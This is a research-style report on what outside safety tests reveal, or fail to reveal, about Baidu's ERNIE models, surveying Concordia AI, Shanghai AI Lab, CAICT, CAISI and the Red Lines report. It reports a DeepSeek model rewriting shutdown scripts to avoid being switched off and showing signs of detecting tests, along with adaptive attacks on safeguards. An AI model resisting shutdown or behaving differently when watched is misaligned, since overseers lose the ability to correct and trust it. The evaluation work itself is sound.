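Some of the most detailed outside tests of Chinese models leave ERNIE out, and it is unclear whether several others include it, so little is known about how ERNIE would respond to requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some findings that seem to be about Baidu actually concern other companies' models.

### Tests for frontier risks

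Concordia AI compares models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covered 15 developers when it launched in 2025. The platform assesses cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. For each, a model receives a capability score for what it knows and can do, and a safety score based on measures such as how often it refuses harmful requests. The platform combines the two scores into a risk index, which is highest for models that are capable but poorly safeguarded.

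Capability and safety scores mean little on their own, because a weak model that answers every question about pathogens may be less dangerous than a very capable one that refuses nine in ten. Baidu's published refusal rate for ERNIE 5.0 is relevant only to safety.

The platform also picks out the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 on capability and 50 on safety, model B scores 60 and 30, and model C scores 55 and 60. The platform would pick out A and B but not C, because A is both more capable and less safe than C.

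It is unclear whether Baidu is among the developers whose models the platform tests. The highlights of the platform's first report, and the figures *Red Lines* takes from that report, cover models from eleven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance. Baidu could be one of the others, but without an ERNIE score, readers cannot compare ERNIE with GLM, DeepSeek, GPT or Claude.

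Other models' results vary too much for their average to be a good substitute. The table shows how the models in the first report, from all countries, did on four tests of their safeguards.

| Test | Stronger results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology questions (SciKnowEval) | 40% of models refused more than 80% | 35% of models refused fewer than 50% |
| Harmful biology questions (SOSBench-Bio) | 15% of models refused more than 80% | 35% of models refused fewer than 20% |
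| Harmful chemistry questions (SOSBench-Chem) | 30% of models refused more than 80% | 25% of models refused fewer than 40% |
| Resistance to 31 ways of getting round safeguards (StrongReject) | 40% of models scored above 80 | 20% of models scored below 60 |

Other Chinese models are a poor guide to how ERNIE's risk has changed, because their trends differ. The risk indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while the biological risk index of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply.

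These results also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from changes in the platform rather than in the models. These findings cover the field as a whole and may not apply to ERNIE.

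Companies can commission a more thorough test. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the same four kinds of risk plus harmful manipulation. DeepSeek commissioned the work but did not review the findings, and the two sides agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the results. The assessment compared DeepSeek's model with GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, but not with ERNIE.

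The assessment is still useful for thinking about Baidu, because it measured how much a model's safety depends on the way people use it. The testers ran DeepSeek's model with and without guardrails, which are extra protections around the model. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. When attackers adapted their approach to get past its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails improved its robustness by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk.

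The shutdown figures call for some caution because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. But if guardrails matter anywhere near as much for ERNIE, a model tested through Baidu's own service could look much safer than it would be on someone else's computer. This matters most for ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which anyone can download. The 5.5 Flash Preview weights have been out for less than two weeks, so it is too early to expect thorough outside tests of them.

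DeepSeek commissioned this assessment after the Future of Life Institute had given it an F for risk assessment, so a company with a poor record can still invite outside testers. No comparable assessment of an ERNIE model is publicly known.

Shanghai AI Lab also tests models for frontier risks, and published an updated analysis, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al.), in February 2026. The lab sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, where red means that the developer should suspend development or deployment. Its 2025 tests put no model in the red zone. This is mildly reassuring about the models tested, but it is unclear whether they included ERNIE.

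Western testers have often left out Chinese models. *Red Lines* points out that the most rigorous studies of AI and biological weapons consistently omit them, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had never mentioned one in its publications. ERNIE's absence from Western tests is therefore weak evidence about Baidu in particular.

### Tests for content security

Chinese academics have built tests of content security, which measure something different. Two of them, CHiSafetyBench and ChineseSafe, check whether a model can tell "safe" text from "unsafe" text as Chinese regulations define them. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored well, and DeepSeek-R1 much better. *Red Lines* takes this as a sign that DeepSeek deliberately aligned its model with official standards.

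A high score, like a pass in the Chinese registration test, is little evidence of how a model handles frontier risks. The tests are also out of date for ERNIE. CHiSafetyBench dates from June 2024 and the latest version of ChineseSafe from April 2025, but Baidu kept its leading ERNIE models closed until it released the ERNIE 4.5 weights in June 2025. Any score for one of those closed models in the original papers would describe an older version that researchers could reach only through Baidu's services, where they couldn't separate the model's behaviour from the company's filters.

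CAISI avoided this problem in its tests of political content by running models on its own machines. It asked 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and measured how much the answers repeated Communist Party talking points. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 25.7% in Chinese, against 1.4% to 3.6% for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The published results also cover models from Moonshot and Alibaba, but not Baidu. CAISI could run the same test on ERNIE 4.5 or 5.5 Flash.

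Academics who don't work on standards also study political censorship. *Red Lines* cites one example, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu's *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026). Refusal rates from this kind of research are easy to misread. A single rate for ERNIE would be close to useless as a measure of safety if it mixed questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, where refusal is a sign of censorship, with questions about how to make a pathogen more dangerous, where refusal is a sign of good safeguards.

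### Official Chinese tests

CAICT has probably tested more Chinese models than its named results suggest. Its July 2025 round left out Baidu and covered nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk and nine medium risk. The other two presumably did worse. Because nine of the 15 models came from Alibaba, they aren't a representative sample of the Chinese industry.

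Most of CAICT's other results are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether Baidu did well, did badly or took part at all. Such results can still show that Chinese models have a problem, and ChinAI notes that some tests identified high risks. But anonymous results put no public pressure on the company responsible, and customers can't use them to choose a safer model.

CAICT launched a new set of evaluations in 2026 and sought participants through the AI Industry Alliance. Baidu is a plausible participant because it signed the Alliance's safety pledge. But the public would learn little about ERNIE unless CAICT named the models and explained what it tested, since a label such as "medium risk" could refer to forbidden content, cyberattacks or both.

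CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, describes defences as still exploratory and testing as harder than in traditional cybersecurity. A second official benchmark may also arrive soon. In July, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that the authorities had started building one to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Both are real problems for users, but a benchmark limited to them would miss frontier risks.

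### What *Red Lines* establishes about Baidu

The summary of *Red Lines* names Baidu among seven leading Chinese developers whose systems threaten American national security. The body of the report lists ByteDance in Baidu's place, and the other six are Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu.

The body is a better guide than the summary to what the author, Daniel Remler, assessed. In it, he explains how he chose the companies, using measures of intelligence, real-world value and technical design, and describes ByteDance's business alongside the others. A chart of American and Chinese models by size includes ByteDance but not Baidu. The summary may contain a mistake, or a name left over from an earlier draft.

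More importantly, the main test results in the assessment all come from other companies' models.

| Finding in *Red Lines* | Whose models? | What does it measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful biology questions fell from 98% to 6% | Tencent | Frontier risks |
| Refusal on the same test fell from 96% to 7% | ByteDance | Frontier risks |
| Refusal on the same test fell from 34% to less than 1% | MiniMax | Frontier risks |
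| Refusal of harmful cyber requests at less than half the rate of GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek | Frontier risks |
| A score of 38.6% on virology questions, against a human average of 22.6% | DeepSeek | Frontier risks (capability) |
| Agents 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions | DeepSeek | Security of AI agents |

The three sharp drops in refusal rates, which come from Concordia's platform, are the most alarming of these results. *Red Lines* attributes them to the companies' move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It argues that Chinese developers add safeguards to each generation of models ad hoc instead of carrying them forward, and that refusal rates recovered only after public tests exposed the problem.

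Baidu also moved to reasoning models, so ERNIE's refusals may have collapsed in the same way. But results from three other companies don't establish that Baidu had the problem, particularly since Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking reached high refusal rates, according to the report. Running the same questions on successive ERNIE models could show whether it did.

Some of the report's broader claims apply to Baidu. *Red Lines* says that no technical paper on a Chinese model mentions testing for biological risks, and Baidu's technical report on ERNIE 5.0 lists no such test. *Red Lines* also says that Chinese law requires companies in China to assist state intelligence work and to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before disclosing them publicly. These laws give foreign users reason to worry about sending confidential data to ERNIE through Baidu's service, though the risk is much smaller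 for someone running downloaded weights on their own machine. The laws are not evidence of whether ERNIE refuses dangerous requests.

*Red Lines* recommends that the US Department of Commerce assess major releases from "the seven Chinese developers" within 72 hours, but its summary and body list different developers. Officials using the summary's list would test ERNIE but might overlook ByteDance, while officials using the body's list might leave ERNIE untested.

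### The leaked censorship dataset

A leaked dataset also appears to link Baidu to censorship. *Red Lines*, relying on a March 2025 analysis by the China Media Project, describes the dataset as coming "from a server linked to Baidu". The dataset contained prompts for AI models to sort content into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring services", with military, social and political material as the highest priority.

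The server is the only connection to Baidu that *Red Lines* reports. The paper doesn't say that Baidu wrote the prompts, owned the data or supplied the model. Baidu runs a cloud platform that rents servers to other organisations, so the dataset could easily have belonged to a customer. Baidu may also have built the system itself, but the location of the data is weak evidence for that. Prompts that named ERNIE, or account records showing that Baidu staff had created the files, would be much stronger evidence.

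Proof that Baidu had built the system would be serious evidence that the company was helping to monitor and censor people. It would not show how well ERNIE resists misuse, because it concerns how someone chose to use a language model. The task itself also isn't evidence that the system used ERNIE, since any advanced model can sort text into categories.
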